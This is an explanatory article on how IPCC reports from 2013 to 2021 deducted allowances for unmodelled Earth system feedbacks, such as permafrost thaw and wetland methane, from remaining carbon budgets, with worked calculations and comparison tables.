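# Deductions for unrepresented Earth system feedbacks in remaining carbon budgets

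## How a remaining carbon budget is calculated and what the models leave out

A remaining carbon budget is the net amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) that people can still emit from a stated date while keeping global warming to a stated limit with a stated probability. It converts a temperature goal, such as the 1.5°C and "well below 2°C" limits in the 2015 Paris Agreement, into an amount of emissions that governments can use for planning. The best-known estimates come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In 2021 the IPCC put the budget for an even chance of holding warming to 1.5°C at 500 billion tonnes of CO2 (GtCO2), counting from the start of 2020. Six more years of emissions and revisions to the science have reduced it to 130 GtCO2, according to Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory*.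 People emitted about 42 GtCO2 in 2025.

The models used to calculate remaining carbon budgets omit some natural responses to warming. Most of them, for example, leave out the carbon released by thawing permafrost. The IPCC's allowance for these omissions, called the feedback deduction, was zero in 2013, about 100 GtCO2 in 2018, and 26 ± 97 GtCO2 per degree of further warming in 2021.

### Why warming follows total emissions

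Carbon budgets are possible because global temperature rises almost in proportion to the total CO2 that people have emitted. The transient climate response to cumulative CO2 emissions (TCRE) is the warming per unit of CO2 emitted. In *Global Carbon and Other Biogeochemical Cycles and Feedbacks*, the carbon-cycle chapter of the IPCC's 2021 report, Canadell, Monteiro and colleagues put TCRE at 1.65°C per 1000 PgC, with a likely range of 1.0 to 2.3°C. A petagram of carbon (PgC) is a billion tonnes of carbon, or 3.664 GtCO2 with the oxygen included, so in the budget's units TCRE is about 0.45°C per 1000 GtCO2.

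Warming rises in a nearly straight line with cumulative CO2 emissions because two effects roughly cancel. The heat-trapping effect of CO2 grows with the logarithm of its concentration, so each extra tonne in the air traps a little less additional heat than the one before. On its own, this would flatten the line. But as emissions accumulate, the ocean also becomes less able to absorb heat and CO2, which leaves more of both at the surface and in the air. The two effects stay roughly in balance because much the same ocean mixing carries heat and carbon into deep water.

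Plants and soils have little to do with why warming rises linearly with total CO2 emissions, but they account for much of the uncertainty about how steeply it rises. Canadell and colleagues have high confidence that warming stays proportional to total emissions up to at least 1500 PgC, and medium confidence up to 3000 PgC. People had emitted about 655 PgC by the end of 2019, so the Paris Agreement's temperature limits fall well within the tested range.

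For policy, this means that warming depends on total CO2 emissions and hardly on their timing, and that it stops only when net CO2 emissions fall to about zero, whatever the chosen limit. Neither rule applies to methane, which breaks down within a decade or so and whose warming depends more on the yearly rate of emission than on the cumulative total. Permafrost could also weaken the rule about timing, because frozen ground keeps thawing and decaying long after the air above it has warmed. If it released enough carbon, warming would no longer rise linearly with cumulative emissions and would also depend on the path taken to a given total.

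### The budget equation

By the late 2010s researchers had published a confusing spread of budgets for nominally the same temperature limits. Some of the spread came from definitions: the choice of how to measure global temperature could by itself move an estimate by more than 400 GtCO2. Rogelj, Forster and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating and tracking the remaining carbon budget for stringent climate targets*, proposed splitting the calculation into parts that anyone could check and update one at a time:

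Remaining budget = (temperature limit − warming to date − future non-CO2 warming − ZEC) ÷ TCRE − feedback deduction

The temperature limit is a political choice. The other five quantities are the components that scientists have to estimate.

Warming to date is the human-caused part of the temperature rise since 1850–1900. In 2021, the IPCC estimated it at 1.07°C for 2010–2019. Earth System Science Data's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) gives 1.37°C for 2025, which leaves 0.13°C below the 1.5°C limit before the other subtractions.

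Future non-CO2 warming covers the effects of methane, nitrous oxide, aerosols (fine particles in the air) and other causes apart from CO2, up to when net CO2 emissions reach zero. It can grow even if climate policy succeeds, because sulphur pollution from burning fuel cools the planet, and cleaner energy removes that cooling. Researchers estimate this term with emulators, which are simple, fast models tuned to reproduce the results of larger ones. For scenarios with deep emission cuts, the IPCC's central estimate was 0.1 to 0.2°C above the 2010–2019 level. Part of the uncertainty is about how far people will choose to cut methane and other non-CO2 emissions.

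The zero emissions commitment (ZEC) is the warming or cooling that occurs after net CO2 emissions reach zero. The ocean is still adjusting to past heating, which raises surface temperature, but it is also still absorbing CO2, which lowers it. Canadell and colleagues use a central value of zero, ±0.19°C, over half a century. Most of the models used for that estimate do not include permafrost carbon, so the estimate largely omits emissions from thawing ground.

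With the 2021 values, subtracting 1.07°C of past warming from the 1.5°C limit leaves 0.43°C. Subtracting about 0.1°C for non-CO2 warming, and nothing for ZEC, leaves 0.33°C. Dividing by 0.45°C per 1000 GtCO2 gives roughly 730 GtCO2. People had already emitted 210 GtCO2 between the middle of the reference decade and the end of 2019, so about 520 GtCO2 remained. The feedback deduction and rounding to the nearest 50 GtCO2 bring this to the published 500 GtCO2. An error of 0.1°C in any of the temperature terms changes the budget by about 220 GtCO2.

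Everything inside the bracket is in degrees because each item uses up part of the same warming allowance. The feedback deduction is made after the division, in tonnes, because the simplest kind of feedback is a release of CO2. A tonne of CO2 from thawed tundra warms the planet as much as a tonne from a power station, so it reduces what people can emit by a tonne. For other feedbacks, such as when warming releases methane or darkens the land surface, researchers first have to work out how much CO2 would have had the same effect, then subtract that amount.

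Rogelj and colleagues expected many of these feedbacks to differ between emission scenarios, to respond unevenly to temperature and, in some cases, to play out only over long periods, so the size of the deduction depends on the year in which the count stops. A feedback that grew in proportion to temperature in every scenario could be included in TCRE instead, as long as it was not also deducted separately. Rogelj and colleagues rated scientific understanding of warming to date as "medium to high", of most aspects of TCRE as "low to medium" and of the feedback term as "very low", the lowest rating of any term.

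### What "unrepresented" means

A feedback is a response to warming that amplifies or reduces it. Land and ocean currently absorb over half of the CO2 that people emit, and warming weakens that uptake. UC Davis' *Fossil Fuel CO2 Emissions Hit Record High in 2025* describes research that attributes 8% of the rise in atmospheric CO2 since 1960 to this weakening.

Earth system models, which simulate the climate together with the carbon cycle, already include that feedback. TCRE therefore includes its effect, and the deduction must exclude it. A process counts as unrepresented only if it is missing from the models behind the budget.

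It is easy to deduct by accident for an effect that the models already include. *Leveraging Multi-Model Land-Use Emissions Reveals a Rising Airborne Fraction of Atmospheric CO2* (2026) finds that the share of emitted CO2 staying in the air has risen over six decades, whereas the IPCC described it in 2021 as nearly constant at about 44%. As a rough illustration, the paper then shrinks the 1.5°C budget in proportion. But as the paper notes, the models behind the IPCC's budgets already project a gradually rising share, so the IPCC's figure already includes at least some of that cut.

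Permafrost carbon is the clearest case of a well-known process that models leave out. None of the Earth system models used for the IPCC's 2013 report simulated it, and most of the next generation did not either. On average, the newer models simulate the permafrost region gaining carbon as the climate warms, whereas those that include frozen carbon simulate it losing carbon, so leaving the process out gets the direction of the change wrong.

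The gap has practical causes. Ground ice melts and hillsides collapse over distances far smaller than the grid cells of a global model. Measurements are sparse because conditions vary from site to site, change widely with the seasons and are hard to monitor year-round in the Arctic. Frozen soils built up their carbon over thousands of years and can keep losing it for centuries, so the simulations must be long, and every added process uses some of the limited computing time. Emulators also omit some feedbacks. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) had to add permafrost thaw and dieback of the Amazon rainforest to FaIR, a widely used emulator, even though it describes the science of both as good enough to model.

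The main processes that the models lack, or contain only in part, are these:

- Gradual permafrost thaw: the soil above the permafrost thaws deeper and for longer each year, and microbes turn the newly thawed plant remains into CO2 and methane.
- Abrupt permafrost thaw: ice-rich ground collapses into slumps and lakes, which exposes deep carbon within years or decades, and none of the Earth system models in the 2021 assessment simulated this.
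- Wetland methane: microbes in waterlogged soil produce more methane as it warms, and models agree on the direction of the change but not on its size.
- Fire: hotter and drier weather burns more vegetation and peat, and only some models include wildfire.
- Nutrient limits: shortages of nitrogen and other nutrients hold back the extra growth that plants could get from more CO2, although faster decay in warmer soil also frees nutrients and offsets part of the carbon loss.
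- Aerosols and atmospheric chemistry: warming alters natural emissions such as dust, sea salt and plant vapours, along with the reactions that remove methane from the air, and the combined effect probably cools.

Most models also omit peat carbon and the behaviour of soil microbes. Some of the missing processes counteract warming, so accounting for all of them could in principle increase the budget. Permafrost and wetlands reduce it, and the net effect has to be determined by measurement and modelling.

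### Probability and confidence

The IPCC publishes several budgets for each temperature limit, one for each chance of staying within it. For 1.5°C, counted from 2020, it gave 900 GtCO2 for a 17% chance, 500 for 50%, 400 for 67% and 300 for 83%. The differences mostly reflect uncertainty about TCRE. If TCRE is near the top of its range, at 0.63°C per 1000 GtCO2, the 0.33°C in the worked example allows only about 520 GtCO2, compared with 730 at the central value. Subtracting the 210 GtCO2 already emitted leaves about 310, close to the published figure for an 83% chance. The choice of probability matters more now that the budget is small. Climate Change Tracker puts the remaining budget at 130 GtCO2 for a 50% chance but 30 for an 83% chance.

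Joeri Rogelj, who worked on the IPCC's estimates, explains in *A deep dive into the IPCC's updated carbon budget numbers* (2021) that a policy built on a 50% budget will overshoot the temperature limit in one case out of two unless governments tighten it along the way.

That probability leaves out several uncertainties that the IPCC lists separately. Uncertainty about past warming alone could shift the budget by 550 GtCO2 in either direction, which is more than the whole 1.5°C budget as of 2020. ZEC could shift it by 420 GtCO2, and the climate's response to non-CO2 emissions by at least 220 GtCO2. Canadell and colleagues did not combine all of these uncertainties into one distribution, because some depend on each other and some come from choices rather than chance. An "83% chance" therefore holds only if the central estimates of past warming and the other separately listed terms are about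 right.

They did make one less obvious allowance for missing processes, within TCRE itself. They calculated a 90% chance that the true value lies between 1.0 and 2.3°C per 1000 PgC, but called this range only "likely", partly because the evidence did not cover every component of the Earth system. This widens the spread between the budgets for different probabilities without changing the central estimate, whereas the feedback deduction does change it.

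In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. A separate scale, from "very low" to "very high" confidence, rates findings by how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. In the 2021 report, there is high confidence that thawing permafrost will release carbon, but low confidence in when and how much. For fire, there is medium confidence that the feedback adds to warming and very low confidence in its size. Low confidence in a number does not mean that the number is small. The budgets as a whole are rated medium confidence for this century but very low confidence for holding temperature steady after 2100, which Canadell and colleagues attribute to Earth system feedbacks and ZEC.

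## The deduction in successive IPCC reports

The IPCC first published carbon budgets in 2013, in its Fifth Assessment Report (AR5). It revised them in 2018 in a special report on 1.5°C of warming (SR1.5), and again in 2021 in its Sixth Assessment Report (AR6). All three reports projected that thawing permafrost would release carbon. Most of their models did not include this release, and each report handled the omission differently.

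| Report | Deduction | Where it appears | Period | IPCC's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR5 (2013) | None | Caveat in the text | Not stated | None for the caveat |
| SR1.5 (2018) | About 100 GtCO2 | Side column, next to budgets that exclude it | To 2100, with more afterwards | Limited evidence, medium agreement; medium confidence overall |
| AR6 (2021) | 26 ± 97 GtCO2 per °C of further warming | Inside the headline budget | To 2100 | Low confidence in the exact size |

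### AR5: a caveat without a number

The IPCC's 2013 *Summary for Policymakers* gives budgets for 2°C that count all the CO2 people have emitted since 1861–1880. If CO2 were the only cause of warming, people could emit about 3670 GtCO2 in total and keep a better than 66% chance of staying below 2°C. Allowing for methane, aerosols and other causes reduces this to about 2900 GtCO2. People had emitted 1890 GtCO2 by 2011, so roughly 1000 GtCO2 remained.

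AR5 therefore quantified the effect of non-CO2 warming, 770 GtCO2 in this example, but gave no figure to subtract for permafrost. It covered permafrost in half a sentence, alongside other greenhouse gases and falling aerosol pollution, as something that "will also lower the cumulative CO2 emissions for a specific warming target".

The IPCC called it virtually certain that near-surface permafrost would shrink as the world warmed, so doubt about the thaw does not explain the gap. It projected that the permafrost area would fall by 37% by the end of the century under its lowest emission scenario and by 81% under its highest. It also estimated, with low confidence, that 50 to 250 billion tonnes of carbon would escape as CO2 or methane over the century. If all of that came out as CO2, it would amount to 180 to 920 GtCO2.

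But the range applied only to the highest scenario, RCP8.5, in which the world warms by about another 3.7°C by the last two decades of the century. A budget for 2°C depends on how permafrost responds to much less warming. Dividing the range by 3.7 gives roughly 50 to 250 GtCO2 per degree, well above the 26 that the IPCC adopted in 2021, although the later figure also counts feedbacks that cool the planet. The division is crude because it treats methane as if it were CO2 and assumes that the release grows in proportion to warming. In 2021, Canadell and colleagues still had only low confidence in how proportional the release would be.

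AR5's budget calculations also had no separate term for feedbacks that the models lacked, and no obvious place to add one. Working Group I, which assesses the physical science, added up emissions in model runs of a high-emission scenario until the simulated temperature crossed the limit. This count necessarily excluded any carbon that permafrost released afterwards. Working Group III, which assesses ways to cut emissions, took its totals from scenarios that met the limit.

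### SR1.5: 100 GtCO2 beside the budget

The deduction became a separate term in 2018, in SR1.5's chapter on emission pathways, *Mitigation Pathways Compatible with 1.5°C in the Context of Sustainable Development*. Rogelj, Shindell and colleagues (2018) noted that AR5's method relied on implicit assumptions about warming to date, future non-CO2 warming and TCRE. They estimated each of these explicitly, using an early version of the budget equation above. They put the remaining budget for 1.5°C, from the start of 2018, at 580 GtCO2 for an even chance and 420 GtCO2 for a two-thirds chance.

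The budgets in the main table are labelled as excluding additional Earth system feedbacks. A separate column, listed among the uncertainties, notes that these feedbacks reduce the budgets by about 100 GtCO2 "on centennial time scales". This figure is based on one simple scaling study and a handful of studies of individual feedbacks, and it is the same for 1.5°C and 2°C.

SR1.5 words the deduction differently in different parts. In the body of the chapter, Rogelj and colleagues wrote of a reduction by "an order of magnitude of 100 GtCO2", which could cover 50 or 200. In the chapter's executive summary, the budgets are "approximately 100 GtCO2 lower". In the summary for policymakers of the IPCC's *Global Warming of 1.5 ºC*, the feedbacks reduce budgets by "up to 100 GtCO2" this century, which turns a rough central value into a ceiling. The chapter gives little support for a ceiling, since one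 study it cites found a reduction of 116 GtCO2 from permafrost and wetlands alone. In 2021, Canadell and colleagues still described the SR1.5 figure as "up to 100" in one passage and "about 100" in another.

The summary also omits the basis for the confidence rating. The chapter gives the deduction medium confidence overall, based on "limited evidence, medium agreement". The summary includes only "medium confidence", so a policymaker who read no further would not have learned that the evidence was limited.

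The headline budget in SR1.5 is meant to limit peak warming and runs until net CO2 emissions reach zero, which happens around 2050 in pathways that hold warming to 1.5°C. The 100 GtCO2 deduction applies to 2100. Rogelj and colleagues wrote that subtracting it would make the budget more suitable for temperature targets in 2100 but also more uncertain. So a government that wanted to keep warming at or below 1.5°C for the rest of the century, rather than only until net zero, should have worked with about 480 GtCO2 for an even chance, or 320 for a two-thirds chance. Rogelj and colleagues also expected, with medium confidence, a further reduction for the period after 2100, but gave no amount.

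The literature in 2018 did not show how much warming would follow net zero emissions for budgets this small, so Rogelj and colleagues also included that uncertainty in the same rough 100 GtCO2, this time describing it as applying on "decadal" time scales. In AR6, Canadell and colleagues gave the zero emissions commitment its own column. The deductions in the two reports may therefore differ partly because they were meant to cover different things.

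Joeri Rogelj, a coordinating lead author of the 2018 chapter and a lead author of the 2021 one, later wrote that the 100 GtCO2 stayed out of the main numbers because this "blanket reduction" was "a crude estimate". This is one participant's account, from a blog post three years after the 2018 report, but it fits the record. The number is round, it does not change with the temperature limit, and the authors rated the evidence as limited. The 2018 text puts more weight on the mismatch of dates. The two reasons are compatible, and either would have been enough to justify putting the deduction in a separate column.

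The omitted deduction of 100 GtCO2 equalled a little under two and a half years of emissions at the 2017 rate. If emissions fall in a straight line to zero, a budget lasts twice as long as it would at constant emissions, so the deduction brings the date of net zero forward by almost five years. For the even-chance budget, emissions would have to reach net zero about 23 years from 2018 instead of about 28.

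Carbon Brief, a climate news site, reported the headline figures of 420 and 580 GtCO2 as 10 and 14 years of current emissions. It said several large uncertainties remained, including whether to count feedbacks such as thawing permafrost.

That was a fair description of the deduction in 2018, because several other entries beside the budgets were larger. Uncertainty about past warming and choices about methane and other non-CO2 emissions could each shift the 1.5°C budget by 250 GtCO2 in either direction. Measuring past warming with a blend of air and sea-surface temperatures, instead of air temperature everywhere, raised the even-chance budget from 580 to 770 GtCO2. Assuming a lognormal distribution for TCRE instead of a normal one would have added 100 to 200 GtCO2, enough to cancel the deduction. Most of the other entries could raise or lower the budget, whereas the authors expected the missing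 feedbacks to lower it.

### AR6: a rate per degree inside the headline

In 2021 Canadell and colleagues replaced the flat deduction with one proportional to further warming. They reduced each budget by 26 ± 97 GtCO2 for every degree of warming above the 2010–2019 average. This is the net effect of separate feedbacks, some of which warm the planet and some of which cool it. The uncertainty is one standard deviation, so the range runs from a deduction of 123 GtCO2 per degree to an addition of 71.

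AR6 moved the deduction from a separate column into the budgets, so every headline figure includes it, among them the 500 GtCO2 for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The figures apply to the 21st century because some of the feedbacks depend on time. This removed the mismatch in SR1.5, where the budget ran to net zero but the deduction ran to 2100.

AR6 also added two feedbacks that the 26 GtCO2 per degree does not cover. Warming changes the amount of ozone in the lower atmosphere and how long methane survives there. The emulator that Canadell and colleagues used for non-CO2 warming already simulates both effects, so they enter the budget through the non-CO2 term. Including them in the deduction as well would have counted them twice.

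The confidence ratings in the two reports apply to different claims, which explains why the IPCC left a figure with medium confidence out of its headline in 2018 but included one with low confidence in its "exact magnitude" in 2021. It is easier to be confident that an effect is of the order of 100 GtCO2 than that a rate is exactly 26 GtCO2 per degree. AR6 also drew on a wider range of feedbacks and on newer evidence. A rate with a standard deviation is also easier to use, because it fits into the budget equation at any temperature limit.

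That convenience depends on the feedbacks growing roughly in proportion to warming. Canadell and colleagues had low confidence that this holds for permafrost or for natural sources of methane and nitrous oxide. The low confidence therefore applies to whether the deduction should scale with warming, as well as to its size.

Moving the deduction inside the budget also made it less visible. The main table of AR6 has separate columns for how far the budget could shift because of non-CO2 emissions, past warming, the zero emissions commitment and errors in recent emissions. It no longer has the feedback column from 2018, which showed readers of SR1.5 that a deduction still had to be made. The AR6 budget already includes the deduction, and readers have to go to a note under the table to find out how small it was (26 ± 97).

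The chapter's executive summary describes the missing feedbacks in more worrying terms than the estimate suggests. Canadell and colleagues called them "identified additional amplifying risk factors" that mostly make temperature limits harder to meet. But if the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, 26 ± 97 implies only about a 60% chance that the feedbacks reduce the budget at all. The wording fits permafrost and wetlands, which clearly add to warming, better than it fits the net figure, which also includes cooling feedbacks.

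### The 1.5°C budget with each deduction

The 1.5°C worked example above gave 523 GtCO2 (rounded to 520) before the feedback deduction. With 0.43°C of warming left below the limit, the AR6 deduction is 0.43 × 26, or 11 GtCO2, which leaves 512. Both 523 and 512 round to the published 500, so on these inputs the deduction does not change the rounded budget.

The example uses about 0.1°C for non-CO2 warming, but Canadell and colleagues gave a range of 0.1 to 0.2°C, with the value depending on the total amount of further warming. Only the bottom of the range reproduces the published 1.5°C budget. A value of 0.15°C gives about 400 GtCO2, and 0.2°C gives about 290 GtCO2. The published 2°C budget of 1350 GtCO2 implies non-CO2 warming slightly above 0.2°C. Varying the value within the range therefore changes the 1.5°C budget by up to 220 GtCO2, twenty times the feedback deduction.

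Subtracting SR1.5's flat 100 GtCO2 instead leaves 423 GtCO2, which rounds to 400. If the IPCC had kept its 2018 deduction and included it in the headline budgets, the best-known figure in the 2021 table would have been a fifth lower. The budget for an 83% chance would have been about 200 GtCO2 instead of the published 300.

The next table shows each deduction as a share of the median budget. The budgets start in 2011 for AR5, 2018 for SR1.5 and 2020 for AR6.

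| Budget (even chance) | Size, GtCO2 | Deduction, GtCO2 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR5, 2°C | about 1120 | 0 | 0% |
| SR1.5, 1.5°C | 580 | 100 | 17% |
| SR1.5, 2°C | 1500 | 100 | 7% |
| AR6, 1.5°C | 500 | 11 | 2% |
| AR6, 2°C | 1350 | 24 | 2% |
| AR6, 1.5°C, with the SR1.5 deduction | 523 before deduction | 100 | 19% |

A flat deduction removes a larger share of a smaller budget, so its proportional effect is greatest for the strictest temperature limits and the highest probabilities of staying within them. A deduction set per degree shrinks along with the budget and removes about 2% of it at both 1.5°C and 2°C. The IPCC's switch from a flat deduction to a rate per degree therefore made the most difference at 1.5°C, where the deduction fell by about nine-tenths, compared with about three-quarters at 2°C.

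On the 2021 evidence, the 2018 figure of 100 GtCO2 is more plausible for the 2°C limit than for 1.5°C. At 1.5°C the AR6 deduction is 11 ± 42 GtCO2, which puts 100 about two standard deviations above the central value. At 2°C the deduction is 24 ± 90 GtCO2, and 100 is well within one standard deviation, so the two reports' estimates for that limit are much more consistent than their central values suggest.

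### What else moved the budget

The 1.5°C budget grew substantially between 2013 and 2021 even though the IPCC had started to deduct something for missing feedbacks. Canadell and colleagues separated the causes in a like-for-like comparison, which removes the effect of emissions in the years between reports. These are their results for an even chance of 1.5°C:

| Component | AR5 to AR6, GtCO2 | SR1.5 to AR6, GtCO2 |
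|---|---|---|
| Past warming and starting point | +350 to +450 | No change |
| TCRE | About −100 | No change |
| Non-CO2 warming | Not calculable | No change |
| Zero emissions commitment | No change | No change |
| Missing feedbacks | About −10 | About −10 |
| All changes | +300 to +350 | About the same |

The rows for AR5 do not add up exactly, partly because the older models did not separate CO2 warming from other warming, so one component has no value. At 2°C the total increase since AR5 was larger, at 400 to 500 GtCO2, and the feedback deduction was about 20 GtCO2.

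By far the largest change came from the starting point. AR5's models simulated the whole period since the 19th century, so any error they had built up in warming or emissions carried over into the remaining budget. The later reports start from measured warming in a recent decade and use models only for what comes next. As Rogelj explains, this stops past model errors from accumulating into the future. Most of the increase had already appeared in SR1.5, whose 1.5°C budget was about 300 GtCO2 larger than AR5's.

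The large increase in the budget between 2013 and 2021 came from a better estimate of where the world already stood. The allowance for feedbacks slightly reduced the budget, so the increase does not mean that scientists had become less concerned about permafrost, as a government comparing the two budgets might conclude.

The change from 2018 to 2021 is harder to interpret because the 2018 budget excluded feedbacks and the 2021 budget includes them. Rogelj describes the 1.5°C budget as virtually the same in both reports once the emissions in between are subtracted, with the feedbacks now included as a bonus. The arithmetic supports this, since 580 GtCO2 minus about 85 for two years of emissions and about 10 for feedbacks gives 485, close to the published 500.

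Anyone who followed the 2018 chapter's advice for 2100 and subtracted the 100 GtCO2 for feedbacks would have had a budget of 480 GtCO2 from 2018, or about 395 GtCO2 from 2020. For them, AR6's budget of 500 GtCO2 would have been an increase of roughly 100 GtCO2 in three years, nearly all of it from the smaller feedback deduction. The headline budget hardly changed because the IPCC made the deduction much smaller at the same time as it started including it in the headline figure.

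The claim that past warming made no difference to the budget after 2018 depends on which measure of warming is compared. Canadell and colleagues compared human-caused warming up to 2006–2015, which was 0.97°C in both SR1.5 and AR6. Rogelj compared SR1.5's 0.97°C with AR6's revised figure for total warming over the same period, 0.94°C, and found that this 0.03°C difference alone raised the central budget by about 65 GtCO2, roughly six times the AR6 feedback deduction at 1.5°C.

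For a 67% chance of staying within the temperature limit, the AR6 budgets are about 40 to 60 GtCO2 larger than those in SR1.5 (2018), mainly because the IPCC narrowed the likely range of TCRE from 0.8–2.5°C to 1.0–2.3°C per 1000 PgC. The middle of the range did not change, but very high values became less likely, so budgets that allow for them are larger. At 1.5°C the narrower range added about 50 GtCO2, several times what the new feedback deduction removed.

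By contrast, the budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 2°C shrank by about 60 GtCO2 between the two reports on a like-for-like basis, and the feedback deduction accounts for about 20 GtCO2 of that. This comparison also uses SR1.5 budgets that excluded feedbacks. If the flat 100 GtCO2 had already been subtracted in 2018, the 2°C budget would have risen by about 40 GtCO2 instead.

### What is settled for AR7

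The IPCC has not yet published budgets for its seventh assessment report (AR7), and AR6 does not require AR7's authors to use a particular deduction. Canadell and colleagues presented their deduction as an update to SR1.5, in a framework that they expected others to revise. They pointed to two possible changes, letting TCRE vary with total emissions instead of treating it as constant, and converting the effects of methane, aerosols and other non-CO2 causes into equivalent amounts of CO2. Either could change which feedbacks still need a separate deduction, and AR7's authors would have to check that they did not count any feedback twice.

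They will also have to choose between a flat amount and a rate per degree, and that choice has become more important since 2021. By 2025, only 0.13°C of warming remained before 1.5°C. At AR6's rate, the deduction for that warming is about 3 GtCO2. A flat deduction of 100 GtCO2 would remove about three-quarters of the 130 GtCO2 that Climate Change Tracker estimates is left. A rate per degree suits feedbacks that respond to each new increment of warming, but it is less suitable for permafrost because thawed ground keeps releasing carbon after warming stops.

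## How separate feedbacks are combined into one figure

No model contains all of the missing feedbacks, so the IPCC could not take its deduction from a single simulation. Its figures of 100 GtCO2 in 2018 and 26 GtCO2 per degree of warming in 2021 both came from syntheses, in which researchers collect published estimates of how strongly each feedback responds to warming, add them together and convert the sum into tonnes of CO2.

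The common unit for feedbacks is watts per square metre per degree (W/m² per °C), which measures the extra heat the planet retains, averaged over its surface, for each degree it warms. A positive feedback adds to warming and reduces the budget, while a negative feedback does the opposite.

### The scaling study behind the 2018 figure

Lowe and Bernie (2018), in *The impact of Earth system feedbacks on carbon budgets and climate response*, produced the estimate that SR1.5 mainly relied on. They started from the Earth system models used for AR5 and allowed for permafrost, wetlands and other processes that those models typically lack. The IPCC describes their method as a "simple climate sensitivity scaling approach". Scaling of this kind takes four steps:

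1. Take the strength of each missing feedback from the literature. Lowe and Bernie relied on a 2010 review by Arneth and colleagues of feedbacks between land ecosystems and the climate.
2. Add these strengths to the feedbacks that the models already contain. The result is a higher climate sensitivity, which means more warming for the same amount of greenhouse gas.
3. Raise the warming that the models simulate at each emissions total in the same proportion.
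4. Find the new emissions total at which warming reaches the limit. The deduction is the old total minus the new one.

A small change in sensitivity can have a large effect on the remaining budget, because it applies to all emissions, including past ones. *How much ‘carbon budget’ is left to limit global warming to 1.5C?* (Hausfather, 2018) gives the AR5 models' remaining budget for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C as 268 GtCO2 from the start of 2018. People had already emitted about 2220 GtCO2, so the models allowed roughly 2500 GtCO2 in all. If the climate were 4% more sensitive than in the models, that total would fall by about 100 GtCO2, all of which would come out of the remaining 268 GtCO2.

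That is also about the size of Lowe and Bernie's median result, a reduction of around 100 GtCO2 for the 1.5°C limit and 150 GtCO2 for 2°C. The effects ranged up to about 350 and 500 GtCO2 respectively. Lowe and Bernie called these "initial estimates".

Hausfather gives the same study's results for a two-thirds chance of staying below 1.5°C. The models' budget from 2018 was 118 GtCO2 without the extra feedbacks. Including them gave a best estimate of 67 GtCO2, with a range of −192 to 243. The extra feedbacks could therefore have cut the budget by as much as 310 GtCO2 or increased it by as much as 125. An increase was possible because Lowe and Bernie included some processes that counteract warming. The best estimate fell by only about 50 GtCO2, half the median reduction of 100. The different probability level may explain that, but the study's estimate is still very uncertain.

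SR1.5 used the middle of this range but not the top. Deducting the top value, 350 GtCO2, would have removed 60% of its budget for a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The IPCC also used roughly 100 GtCO2 for both temperature limits, although Lowe and Bernie's median for 2°C was 50% larger.

The IPCC justified the middle value by saying that newer studies of individual feedbacks broadly supported it. Schädel and colleagues had put permafrost carbon release at no more than 90 GtCO2 over forty years in a scenario of moderate warming. Burke and colleagues found that permafrost would reduce the 1.5°C budget by about 20 GtCO2 by 2100. Comyn-Platt and colleagues, who included methane, found a larger reduction, which the chapter's final draft gives as 180 GtCO2 and the published version as 116. Mahowald and colleagues found that carbon release from ecosystems might reach 0.5 to 1.5 GtCO2 a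 year if aerosol pollution stops. Because these results cover different processes over different periods, they support little more than an order of magnitude and give no reason to rule out 350 GtCO2.

The input, Arneth and colleagues' review, was also old. It predates all eight studies that the IPCC used in 2021 to estimate permafrost CO2, the earliest of which is from 2012. The IPCC acknowledged in 2018 that the scaling study relied on an older understanding of the feedbacks.

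The deduction and the SR1.5 budget may also have different starting points. Moving the limit from 1.5°C to 2°C raises total warming since the nineteenth century by a third, but it almost doubles the warming still to come after 2006–2015. Lowe and Bernie's median deduction rises by half between the two limits, and the top of their range by about 40%, which is closer to the increase in total warming. If their deduction does cover all warming since the nineteenth century, it fits the AR5 model budgets, which also start then, better than the SR1.5 budget. SR1.5 starts from measured warming, which already includes any effect the feedbacks have had so far, so it would have counted part of that effect twice.

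### Adding up the feedbacks for AR6

The IPCC calculated its own total for its *Sixth Assessment Report* (AR6). A chart in the report shows the published estimates for each feedback as dots and their average as a bar. Each estimate counts equally in the average, regardless of how plausible the authors thought it was. Some averages are based on only a few studies: five for wetland methane, three for nitrous oxide from the ocean and two for fire.

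The table lists the feedbacks with their strengths. Figures after ± are one standard deviation, and those in brackets are 5–95% ranges.

| Feedback | Strength, W/m² per °C | Where the budget counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Land and ocean absorb more carbon as CO2 rises | −1.46 ± 0.41 | TCRE |
| Warming weakens that absorption | +0.24 ± 0.17 | TCRE |
| CO2 from thawing permafrost | +0.09 (0.02 to 0.20) | Deduction |
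| Methane from wetlands | +0.03 ± 0.01 | Deduction |
| Methane from thawing permafrost | +0.01 (0.003 to 0.04) | Deduction |
| Nitrous oxide from land | +0.02 ± 0.01 | Deduction |
| Nitrous oxide from the ocean | −0.008 ± 0.002 | Deduction |
| Aerosols and atmospheric chemistry | −0.20 (−0.41 to +0.01) | Split between the deduction and the non-CO2 term |
| CO2 from fires | +0.01 to +0.06 | Left out of the sum |

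TCRE already includes the first two feedbacks in the table. The largest of the missing ones, from aerosols and atmospheric chemistry, cools the planet and is nearly as strong as the weakening of carbon absorption. The others are less than half as strong.

The IPCC converted feedbacks from watts per square metre into equivalent amounts of carbon by reversing a method that Gregory and colleagues published in 2009. They had developed it to express carbon-cycle feedbacks in the same unit as physical ones, such as changes in cloud or snow cover. In the original method, if each degree of warming releases 18 PgC from permafrost, part of that carbon stays in the air and raises the concentration of CO2, and the equation for the heat-trapping effect of CO2 then gives 0.09 W/m². The reversed method starts with the heat that a feedback such as wetland methane traps per degree of warming, and calculates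 how much carbon would have to escape as CO2 to trap the same amount.

The published figures pair 0.09 W/m² with 18 PgC, 0.15 with 30 and 0.24 with 50, which implies a ratio of about 200 PgC per W/m². Each 0.01 W/m² therefore corresponds to about 2 PgC, or 7 GtCO2, per degree.

Extra methane from wetlands can be treated as if it were CO2, even though methane breaks down in about a decade. A warmer wetland keeps emitting, and the steady extra flow of methane keeps its concentration elevated for as long as the warmth lasts. This resembles the effect of a single release of CO2, much of which stays in the air for centuries. The equivalence no longer holds if temperature later falls, because the extra methane would disappear within decades and the CO2 would not.

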